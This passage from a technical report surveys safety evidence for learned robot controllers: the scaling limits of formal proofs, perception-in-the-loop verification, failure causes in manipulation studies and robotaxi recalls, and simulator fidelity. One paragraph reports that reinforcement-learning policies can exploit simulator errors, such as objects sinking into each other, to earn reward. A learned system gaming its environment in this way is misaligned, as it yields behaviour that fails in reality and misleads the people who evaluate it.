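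A few results go beyond six variables. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai and others applied a slower, exact method to a 3D quadrotor, which has twelve variables. That seems to be about the limit so far for proofs covering the full state of a single robot with a neural policy. *SCORE* (2026) reaches 500 variables, but with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. On its linear test system, methods that combine neural networks with exact solvers failed beyond two variables.

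### How the cost grows

Splitting boxes requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows. If a proof needs ten intervals along each variable, n variables require 10^n boxes. The table is based on a computer that checks a million boxes a second.

| System | State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
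| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 10^12 | 12 days |
| Four-legged robot with twelve motors | 36 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^22 years |

The four-legged robot needs six variables for the position and orientation of its body, twelve for its joints, and eighteen more for their rates of change. A real verifier splits only the inconclusive boxes instead of using a uniform grid, so it may need far fewer boxes than the table suggests in easy parts of the region and more in difficult ones. The number of boxes still grows steeply with the number of variables. On a uniform grid, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more variables in the same time.

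A better algorithm may not remove the problem. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that exact certification of this kind for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Certifying a particular robot could still be much easier than the worst case.

When a system consists of nearly separate parts, engineers can avoid checking it all together. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this to lines of vehicles, formations of drones and small power grids. When new vehicles joined a line that already had trained controllers, reusing those controllers cut the verification time from 236 seconds to 61. This approach would be harder to apply to a walking robot, because moving one leg shifts the weight on the others.

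### A certificate for a four-legged robot

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) claim a certificate for a far larger robot than these, a four-legged Unitree Go1 trained to hold a handstand on a moving platform. They use contraction, a condition related to Lyapunov stability that requires any two nearby motions of the robot to converge exponentially. A second network supplies a measure of distance between motions, and training penalises the policy when that distance doesn't shrink fast enough.

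In a table covering 2,500 episodes, the new policy never failed, while the same learning method without the contraction penalty failed 99% of the time. The paper's text instead gives failure rates of 10% and 89%, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. In a wind tunnel, the robot stayed within 0.8 metres of its starting point in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, although it had not trained with wind.

The certificate is much weaker than these results. Training checks the contraction condition only at sampled states. To extend the condition to the states in between, the theorem assumes that the robot's equations are smooth and that known constants limit how fast the policy, the distance measure and the sensor readings can change from one state to the next. The equations are not smooth when a foot lands or slips. The theorem also assumes that the robot never leaves the region it explored in training, which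 is close to what a safety proof would need to establish.

Zinage and colleagues don't report the value of their bound for the robot, so a reader can't check whether it meets the theorem's condition. The published proof also has a sign error. The quantity that must be negative includes the required rate of convergence with a plus sign, but the final bound subtracts it. With the sign corrected, every term in the bound is zero or positive, so the bound can't show that the motions converge. The penalty may well be a good way to train a steadier robot, but the evidence for that comes from the trials.

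### Proofs with a camera in the loop

All the proofs above take the state, or a simple measurement of it, as given. Some researchers have tried to include a camera.

One approach treats the perception network as a sensor with limited error. Sarah Dean, Nikolai Matni, Recht and Vickie Ye did this in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) for a robot with known linear equations. They measured the perception error at many sampled states, assumed that it can't change abruptly between them, and designed a controller that tolerates any error within the resulting bound.

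For example, suppose an engineer measures the camera's error in the one-number machine every 0.1 units and never finds more than 0.05, and that the error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Every state is within 0.05 units of a measured one, so the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 everywhere. By the earlier formula, the machine settles within 1.4 × 0.075 = 0.105 of its target.

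The measurements can't establish the figure of 0.5, because a reflection visible from only a narrow range of positions could fall between two samples. The argument also assumes that each state produces essentially the same picture every time. If the lighting or the furniture changes, the engineer has to sample those variations as densely as the robot's position.

A second approach trains a generative network to produce the camera images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz and others, 2021) does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of one per pixel, few enough for a verifier to handle.

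In the 2026 competition, nine tools settled all 60 cases of a benchmark based on this aircraft, proving 59 and refuting one. Each case is a claim that the network stays close to a simpler model of itself, and proving this is a step towards proving that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce, but the real camera may capture a puddle or a parked truck that the generator never learned to produce, so someone still has to test whether the generated images resemble real ones.

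Without a generator, proofs about cameras are possible only for tiny changes. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. In another benchmark, which makes small pixel changes to images of traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, and the best one found counterexamples in 36.

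### What the verifier leaves unproved

The competition's planar quadrotor benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because more of the verification tools can handle the network's simpler operations. A proof for this benchmark therefore applies to an approximation of the equations, which themselves only approximate a real drone. To extend the proof to a real drone, an engineer would need to bound both approximation errors.

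In the worked example, the verifier proved that the distance falls by at least 0.10 at each step. If the real machine's next state can differ from the model's by more than that, the bound no longer guarantees that the machine approaches its target. Li and colleagues explain how to include disturbances of limited size in the proof. But the disturbances become extra inputs that the verifier may also have to split, so a more realistic proof takes more computation.

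Verifiers are software, and they have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers and counterexamples that failed their check, and found one for the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the networks run with rounding errors. Their long-term goal is for every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. An authority that accepted verified policies as evidence would probably need such proofs too.

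### Which robots are within reach

Proofs are realistic today for machines with a handful of state variables, known equations and good measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a typical example, a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. The system has three state variables, and an exact solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region. A proof is also realistic for a drone hovering near a fixed point, provided that it has reliable position data.

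Learned policies have been proved safe mostly on machines that classical controllers already handle with guarantees. A proven neural policy may work from a larger set of starting states than an LQR, which is useful, but few people would require a proof before deploying a pendulum or a hovering drone. Current methods cannot prove that the policy flying Swift, the racing drone, is safe, because Swift flies fast over a large region, has more than six state variables and never settles at a target.

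Walking robots are further from being proved safe, since they add dozens of variables and repeated contact with the ground. Robots that handle household objects are the furthest. Faster verifiers wouldn't be enough for them, because nobody can yet state mathematically which kitchens the proof should cover or what the robot must not do there. For both kinds of robot, requiring a proof of the whole policy would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future, so the practical choice is between relying on tests alone and adding a safety layer, which also needs testing.

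## Whether robots fail through perception or control

Nearly all the proofs described so far concern planning or control. Many roboticists think perception causes more failures. If they are right, even a perfect proof about the controller would prevent few failures.

Suppose perception errors cause 2% of a robot's runs to fail, and control errors cause another 0.1%. A perfect controller would lower the failure rate from 2.1% to 2%, whereas halving the perception failures would lower it to 1.1%. This comparison treats all failures as equally bad. If each control failure did twenty times as much harm, for example because the robot fell on someone rather than picking up the wrong cup, the two causes would do equal harm overall.

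Measuring how often robots fail through perception or control requires sorting failures by cause. Perception fails when the robot's estimate of its surroundings or its own state is wrong. Prediction fails when the robot misjudges how other things will move. Planning fails when the robot has the right information but chooses a bad course, and control fails when the robot doesn't follow the course it chose. Stability theorems address only control. Safety layers also prevent some planning failures if their state estimates are good enough.

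### A stable robot that misses its target

The one-number machine shows how a robot can satisfy its theorem and still fail. An earlier section gave a bound for a sensor error that changes from step to step. If the error e is constant, as when someone has knocked a camera out of line, the result is exact. The loop is

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e

and it comes to rest at x = −1.4e. Let y = x + 1.4e be the distance from that resting point. Then y(k+1) = 0.5y(k), so y² falls by 75% at each step, as in the original proof. The loop is as stable as ever, but it settles in the wrong place. If the camera is off by 5 mm, a gripper that behaves like this stops 7 mm from the hole it was aiming for.

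Better control can remove only part of the miss. With the rule u = −K(x + e), the robot settles at a distance of K/(K − 0.2) times e. This ratio never falls below 1.1, because the loop is stable only for K between 0.2 and 2.2. Adding the accumulated-error term of a PID controller reduces the miss to exactly e, because that term keeps adjusting the command until the measured distance is zero. To get closer, the robot needs a better measurement or a second one.

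The size of the miss also depends on the machine's dynamics. If a machine multiplies its distance from the target by *a* at each step, a controller that cancels the drift in a single step turns a camera error of *e* into a miss of *a* times *e*. That is 1.2*e* for this machine, but 2*e* for one that doubles its distance at every step. The same camera error causes a larger miss on a machine that is harder to control, and it isn't obvious which part to blame for the difference.

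### How formal arguments set perception aside

People who assess the safety of real systems often analyse the decision rules on the assumption that sensing works, then account for sensing separately. The European study of the collision-warning system ACAS II, which Tedrake quotes, did this explicitly in two steps. The first step assumed perfect surveillance and ideal pilots. It used a model of aircraft encounters, based on radar data from 1998 and 2000, to produce "logic risk ratios" for the warning rules. A risk ratio is the risk of collision with the system as a fraction of the risk without it. The second step combined these ratios with the probabilities of other failures in an event tree, a branching diagram of what can go right or wrong.

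Detection failures can raise the overall risk ratio well above the logic risk ratio. Suppose, hypothetically, that the logic risk ratio is 0.05, but the system fails to detect the other aircraft in 10% of encounters, which leaves the risk in those encounters unchanged. The overall ratio is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. Perfect logic would lower it to 0.10, and perfect surveillance would lower it to 0.05.

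Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, divides the problem in a similar way. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set out its rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules cover following distance, right of way and the proper response to danger. Within their model, a car that obeys the rules never causes a crash. The minimum distance to the car in front is

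d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

The rear car drives at v₁, takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car drives at v₂ and brakes at no more than B. If both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum safe distance is about 40 m. But if the front car is standing still and the sensors measure its speed as 20 m/s, the true minimum is about 65 m. A rear car that keeps the distance it computed is then about 25 m too close, even though the theorem is correct.

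For sensing itself, the paper relies on statistics. It proposes to limit dangerous sensing errors to about one in a billion hours by combining subsystems that rarely fail together. Suppose a dangerous error occurs only if two of three subsystems fail at once, and each fails independently with probability p in any hour. The hourly probability of a dangerous error is then about 3p², so the system would meet the target even if each subsystem failed once in 55,000 hours. This depends heavily on independence. If 1% of one subsystem's failures came in conditions that made another fail too, such as heavy spray, dangerous errors would occur at no less than 180 times the target rate.

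### Counts from robots that handle objects

Robots that handle objects fail often enough for researchers to count the causes. Two studies from November 2026 did so, both in simulation.

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models write and repair programs for a robot arm. The programs combined ready-made skills for perception, grasping and motion planning, so they were not neural policies. Across five tasks, including hanging a wrench on a hook and packing syringes, placement accounted for 49% of failures, planning for 13% and perception for 8%. Failures to grasp an object or to reach a commanded position made up another 11%.

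These figures don't refute the claim that perception is the main problem, because failures were categorized by where they became visible, which may not be where they began. A failure counted as perception only when a perception step stopped with an error, for example because it couldn't find the ring of the wrench. If the step returned a wrong position instead, the program continued and misplaced the object, and the failure counted as placement. Programs that ran to the end without an error accounted for 93% of placement failures.

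Failure counts can be misleading. Only 1% of failures in the wrench task were counted as perception failures, yet Chen and colleagues traced programs' repeated misses of the hook in one experiment to an earlier wrong estimate of the ring. Agents that received only a report on the whole attempt kept adjusting the final reach, and their programs succeeded 7% of the time. When agents also received the result of each skill, including that estimate, the success rate was 90%.

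Other placement failures began in planning. A syringe 150 mm long had to go through an opening 55 mm wide, but in 17 of 19 first attempts, agents without expert-written skills carried or released it flat across the opening. In the part of the study that compared language models, two rounds of repairs cut perception's share of failures from 11% to 7% and raised placement's from 31% to 39%, because better programs got further into the task before failing. Perception's share therefore depends partly on how well the rest of the system works.

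The second study, *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026), did use a neural policy for grasping and releasing, combined with a planner based on a vision-language model and some hand-written movements. In one set of 352 simulated episodes, 231 failed. Manipulation and perception errors accounted for the largest shares of these failures, followed by misunderstandings of the task, such as choosing the wrong container. Typical manipulation failures were slips, drops and grasps of a neighbouring object. In many perception failures, the system never located the target.

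In 79% of the failed episodes, the system also stopped before its time ran out, because it gave up, used up all its planning turns or wrongly declared success. Dropping an object is a control failure, but a robot that noticed the drop and tried again might still have completed the task.

In *CuriousBot* (Wang, Fermoselle and colleagues, 2026), a real Spot robot searched a room by opening drawers, flipping boxes and lifting cloth. It used hand-written skills instead of a neural controller and succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. Wang and colleagues classified the failures by cause, so a bad plan that followed from a wrong map counted as a perception failure. This is better than classifying by symptom, but nine failures are too few to rank the causes. If perception had caused five of the nine, its true share could still be anywhere from 21% to 86%.

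### Changing what a neural policy sees

An end-to-end policy has no separate state estimate that an engineer could check after a failure. Researchers can instead change the policy's observations and measure how much its performance drops.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) used simulation to test neural policies that take camera images and written instructions. It varied the camera angle, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording, object arrangement and the robot's starting pose. Modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30%. The policies were most sensitive to the camera angle and the robot's starting pose. *The Colosseum* (2024), which also tested neural policies in simulation, found lighting among the most damaging changes.

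These policies' sensitivity to camera angle is good evidence that their vision is fragile, but their sensitivity to starting pose is harder to interpret. The robot's joint sensors can measure its pose accurately, so a policy that fails from an unfamiliar pose has probably memorised a motion instead of learning how to reach the object. That is closer to a control failure, though an engineer could also call it a planning failure.

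Dey and colleagues changed how old the policy's information was. Their policy has a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part that acts on current images. They delayed the output of the slow part and ran 960 simulated episodes per condition:

| Age of the slow part's output | Success |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 20.5% |
| About half a second | 23.4% |
| 1.1 to 1.6 seconds | 15.6% |
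| 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, labelled as fresh | 11.2% |
| 2.1 to 3.7 seconds | 9.9% |

The delays in the last row are longer than any in training. In the third and fourth rows, the policy had the same outdated information, and including the information's true age in its input prevented some of the failures. An engineer who found one of those failures in a log could fairly attribute it to the delay in perception or to the policy's overreliance on outdated information.

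### What went wrong in driverless cars

The best records of real robot failures come from driverless cars. During testing, a human driver sits behind the wheel, and companies in California must report each disengagement, in which the driver takes over or the software hands back control. Subho Banerjee and colleagues studied 5,328 of these reports from 2014 to 2017 in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018). They attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control. The cars used many learned components rather than a single end-to-end policy.

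That figure shows that driving software caused more trouble than hardware or computing faults, but it combines perception and control failures. The companies also described the causes in their own words, and a cautious driver may take over when nothing has gone wrong. Crash investigations cover far fewer events but follow each one step by step.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 19 m/s, the car was then over 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it within about 30 metres. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that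 she was crossing into the car's path. When it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid false alarms.

The crash therefore involved failures of perception, prediction and planning, but nothing in the account suggests that the car failed to carry out a command. The board named the human operator, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

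In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was designed to leave the traffic lane. Perception failed because the software misclassified the collision and didn't detect the person under the car. The designers had made the planning decision that the car should move after such a crash, and the control system worked, driving the car to the side of the road as commanded.

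Waymo's recalls cover less serious events but more of them. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company describes the defect on a form for the road-safety agency NHTSA. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Because the car had detected the hazard, this was a planning failure rather than a perception failure. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding.

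The school-bus recall of December 2025 looks similar. In the first event described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The car must have detected the bus, though it may have stopped detecting the arm.

The freeway cases were not all clearly perception failures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in April 2026, a perception failure, and drove into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The update that followed improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

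The update did not end the problem. In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered 4,488 vehicles. California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways earlier that month. Hogan mentions in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

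The table adds three older recalls. One of them, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records, applied to 1,212 vehicles.

| Waymo recall | What the cars did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an angle | Prediction |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole, because the software rated the damage from hitting it too low | Planning |
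| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Perception or planning |
| December 2025 | Passed school buses that had stopped | Planning, perhaps also perception |
| May 2026 | Drove into floodwater after detecting it | Planning |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception and planning |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Perception or planning |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Perception or planning |

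None of these eight recalls points to a failure of control in the narrow sense, and better guarantees for steering and braking would probably have prevented none of them. That supports the half of the perception claim that says control is not the main problem. But the recalls don't show that perception is, because planning is a likely or possible cause of seven. In several, the car appears to have detected enough to act correctly but still taken the wrong action.

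A proof about planning might not have helped, because someone has to write the right requirement first. If Waymo had required only that cars slow down for deep water, the car in the flood would have met the requirement. The requirement itself would then have been wrong, which is a validation fault, and engineers would have discovered it only by considering floods in advance or by encountering one.

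Cars are also relatively easy to control, because engineers have good equations for how a car moves and a robotaxi rarely drives near the limits of its tyres. Control failures may be missing from the recalls because classical methods already prevent them. If so, the recalls don't show that other robots could do without those methods.

### Where control is the limit

Robots with harder dynamics do have control failures. A robot can locate a glass exactly and still drop it, because friction and contact forces determine whether the glass slips. Wang and colleagues' list of action failures on the real Spot includes loose grasps, early releases and unexpected contact with objects, all with a correct map and plan. In the four-drone races described earlier, motion capture gave the drones accurate positions, yet not every drone with a learned controller completed the distance, so perception can explain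 little of those failures.

Perception and control also interact, which makes it hard to say which is worse. Xu, Lee and colleagues studied this in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), using a pole balancing on a cart. The controller received the position of only one point on the pole, measured from depth or colour images. They varied the height of that point and the noise in its measured position.

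Anyone can try the first change by balancing a broom while looking at its tip, and then while looking near the hand. The second is much harder. Control theory explains why with a limit that no linear controller can beat. For a light pole with a small weight at the tip, the loop must amplify measurement noise at some frequency by a factor of at least

(1 + √(1 − h)) / (1 − √(1 − h))

where h is the height of the visible point as a fraction of the pole's length. The factor is 1 at the tip, 3 at three quarters of the way up, 5.8 at the middle and 14 at one quarter. The pictures may be equally sharp in all four cases. What changes is how much the position of the visible point reveals about where the pole is about to go.

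Such limits are derived for linear controllers working from an exact model, but Xu and colleagues found that they carried over to neural networks trained on images. The study compared reinforcement learning with a robust controller based on a measured model. Where the theory predicted a harder problem, the learned controllers performed worse and needed more training data.

If a robot balancing a pole failed because it could see only a low point on the pole, the failure would look like a perception failure in a log, because the estimate of the pole's angle would be poor. But an engineer could fix it by raising the visible point or using a longer pole, without improving the vision software. Control theory is useful here, even though nobody has proved anything about the neural network, because it shows which designs will tolerate the errors that perception is bound to make.

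### The data that would settle the matter

The most direct test is to replace one part of the robot with a perfect version and see which failures disappear. Two of the studies above report results of this kind, and they suggest opposite answers.

Chen and colleagues gave some agents exact positions and shapes from the simulator instead of camera images. On the wrench task, these agents' programs still succeeded less than 10% of the time because their strategies were poor. A comparison group that worked from images throughout ended at 63%.

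Wang and colleagues let three vision-language models choose the robot's actions from images while a person carried out the manipulation, so the execution was close to perfect. The models' average success rates ranged from 22% to 32%, and more than two thirds of the attempts failed for reasons that better control could not have fixed. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, so newer ones would probably fail less often.

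Neither study replaced each part in turn in the same robot. A company could do that with its logs, by rebuilding each failure in a simulator and replaying it separately with correct perception, correct predictions, a better plan, and exact control. The shares of failures prevented by each change would not have to add up to 100%, because more than one change might prevent the same failure. Giving each failure a single label hides this overlap. Of 100 failures, for example, perfect perception might prevent 70 and perfect control 50, including 20 that either one alone would prevent.

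An end-to-end policy has no perception module to replace, so testers could instead make changes that are about equally common in the robot's real workplace, such as a new lamp and a more slippery floor, and compare how much each lowers the success rate.

Each failure would also need a record of the harm it did, since a proof that prevents one fall onto a child may matter more than a camera that prevents fifty dropped plates. About 100 serious failures, drawn at random, would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that perfect control would prevent. Operators of large fleets may already have that many in their logs, but the recall reports described here do not separate control failures from other causes, and in at least one case the company joined the possible causes with "and/or".

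## How well simulation predicts real robots

Replaying a failure in a simulator shows its cause only if the simulated robot fails for the same reason as the real one. The argument for relying on tests also depends on simulators, because a computer can run thousands of trials in the time a real robot takes to run one.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

Developers use simulators both to train policies and to test them. An error in the simulator can make the trained policy worse. A test on the real robot may reveal the problem, but a test in the same simulator can't, because the simulator has the same error that the policy adapted to.

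An error in the simulator can hide an unstable controller. Suppose a simulator of the one-number machine, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + b·u(k), uses a motor strength of b = 1, but the real motor is twice as strong. Training produces the policy u = −1.2x, which brings the simulated machine to its target in a single step, so a million simulated test runs all succeed. On the real machine, each step multiplies x by 1.2 − 2 × 1.2 = −1.2, so the machine swings past the target and ends up 20% further away each time. A second simulator, built from separate measurements of the motor, would have revealed the failure in one run.

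Reinforcement learning may also exploit a simulator's errors, because it reinforces any behavior that earns reward. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay by a technology investor, gives the example of MuJoCo, a physics engine that lets touching objects sink slightly into each other. A policy can learn to rely on this effect, which doesn't occur with real objects. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that exploits such an error or reaches new states.

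A policy trained only to imitate recordings of real robots can't have adapted to a simulator's errors. Simulation is therefore a fairer test of it than of a policy trained in simulation, although unfamiliar simulated images may cause it to make mistakes.

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real robot. Part of it comes from sensing, because simulated camera images are usually cleaner than real ones. Part comes from the actuators, because real motors respond late and have friction and wear. The rest comes from contact, where objects stick, slip and let go too abruptly for a physics engine to compute exactly.

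Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe two ways to reduce the gap between simulation and real robots. Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, which is laborious and often impossible. They can also use domain randomisation, which teaches the policy to cope with the simulator's errors but can reduce its performance.

The one-number machine illustrates the trade-off. Suppose training draws b at random between 0.5 and 2.5 and minimises the average squared distance after one step. The result is almost exactly u = −0.7x, the rule from the earlier sections. This policy works well on the real machine, where b = 2, because it multiplies the distance by −0.2 at each step. If b had been 1, the policy would only have halved the distance at each step, while a policy trained for b = 1 would have reached the target in one step.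 Randomising b also doesn't protect against errors the engineer didn't think to vary, such as a delay in the motor.

Hwangbo and colleagues simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, using standard equations for its rigid parts and a small neural network for its motors. Each of the robot's twelve joints contains a spring, and no available equation described the motors accurately enough. The team moved the robot's legs for about four minutes, logged over a million samples of how the motors responded, and trained the network to predict the force from the commands. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no policy needed more than eleven hours of training on one personal computer.

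The team then randomised some of what remained uncertain. According to a passage quoted in Tedrake's slides, they shifted the centres of mass by up to 2 cm either way, changed the mass of each part by up to 15%, and moved the joint positions by up to 2 cm. These ranges are narrow compared with the 40% or more that the developers of the Abu Dhabi racing drone used for most quantities. Hwangbo's team had measured the motors first, which probably left less to randomise.

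The real ANYmal's average speed was 2.2% off the commanded speed, compared with 1.1% in simulation. The robot also ran 25% faster than its previous record. A good simulator can therefore match the real robot very closely for walking on firm ground.

Domain randomisation works for cameras too. In 2017 OpenAI trained a network only on simulated images with unrealistic textures, lighting and camera angles. According to *Fifty Failures a Day*, the network located real objects to within 1.5 cm. But randomisation can need a lot of computing. Tedrake (2019), in *Robust Control with Perception in the Loop*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that training a robot hand with a Rubik's cube took roughly 13 thousand simulated years.

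Errors in simulated contact can make a test fail even when the policy acts correctly. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that correctly placed a can in a basket, after which the can shot out at 22 m/s. The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and it pushed the two apart within a few milliseconds. The calculated overlap in such cases is typically about 2 cm. The benchmark counted the ejection as the policy's failure.

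On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of this policy's 44 failures involved such an ejection. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, since the success rate rose only from 83% to 87% when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with the ejections suppressed. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations had the same fault. Using a smaller threshold in the engine's collision software removed the ejections, and the simulated ranking of five policies then followed their ranking on a real robot.

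### Testing a robot that loads a dishwasher

The Toyota Research Institute used simulation to produce evidence about its dish-loading robot. Toyota Research Institute (2019) named reliability as a big obstacle for home robots and asked readers to imagine one that broke a dish every week. Loading a dishwasher is harder than dropping objects into a bin because the robot must work out each dish's shape, position and orientation before placing it. The institute wrote in The Robot Report that the robot can run for hours without disruption.

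According to Tedrake's slides, engineers on the team tested it by writing scenario files that gave the starting conditions, physical parameters and sensor noise, each as an exact value or a probability distribution. The files also stated the success criteria as constraints on the simulated system. A computer then drew scenarios at random, ran them, and reported the failures.

The first failures came from the simulator. As Tedrake puts it, "First you find bugs in your simulator!" Fixing the simulator first matters because changing the robot to suit a faulty simulator may make the real robot worse. Once the simulator was sound, the engineers improved the robot, then made the tests more random and looked for new failures.

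Two of the changes involved the dishwasher's racks. The engineers switched to a motion planner that was less sensitive to a rack's starting position. They also began randomizing the positions of the other racks, which the tests had previously left at zero. In a subtler bug, the robot determined that it could place a mug, started to move, and then stopped because the rack appeared to be closed. The slides list this bug alongside the addition of calibrated noise to the robot's perception of the rack.

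Random sampling had been enough to find the failures so far, which suggests that they were fairly common, since rare failures would require a deliberate search. The team also made the simulated tests harder than reality. A high score on these tests is reassuring, but it isn't an estimate of the real success rate, and the tests are harder only in the respects the team chose to vary. Tedrake asks whether anyone can simulate everything in a kitchen, including napkins, ketchup and soba noodles.

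He hypothesizes that a "sufficiently rich sandbox" is enough to begin deployment, and that the robots in use will then supply the cases the simulator lacks. The slides show that the method finds bugs but not how well it predicts performance, because they don't compare failure rates in simulation with those on the real robot.

### Comparing simulated and real success rates

Other researchers have made that comparison by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots. They usually report Pearson's correlation r, which is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. A high r doesn't require the rates to be equal. If three policies succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time on the real robot but 10%, 20% and 30% in simulation, r is 1.

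A second measure, mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order. If the simulator reverses two policies whose real success rates are 60% and 50%, the violation is the difference, 0.10. The score is the average of each policy's worst violation, and it is zero when the simulator orders every pair correctly.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure and SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. They used photographs of the real scene as backgrounds and tuned the simulated arm to follow recorded movements. For six saved versions of policies on one of the robots, r averaged 0.924 and the rank violation 0.056. The study covered about 1,500 trials.

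Since then, researchers have automated much of the work of copying a scene. *PolaRiS* (2025) turns short video scans of a room into a simulation of it. Other researchers have replaced the physics engine with a learned video model, which generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one such system, which a team at Google DeepMind built on the video generator Veo 2.

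Five studies add to this evidence. Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm for *SO-101 Bench*. *MANIGUARD* (2026) measured safety as well as success. *X2Real* (2026) compared results across tasks. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used learned video models.

| Study | Kind of simulator | What it compared | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
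| Li and colleagues | Physics engine with real backgrounds | 6 saved policies | 0.92 |
| Hickok | Physics engine, scanned room | 5 policies, 225 real trials | 0.90 |
| *MANIGUARD* | Physics engine | 12 combinations of policy and conditions, 360 real trials | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | Physics engine | One policy on several tasks | 0.96, or 0.74 with precision tasks |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Learned video model | One policy under several changes to the scene | 0.86 |
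| Jeon and Ye | Learned video model | 8 policies | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Learned video model | 6 policies, 540 matched trials | 0.98 |

Some of these figures are easier to achieve than others. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the video model received the first image and each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. This removes one source of prediction error.

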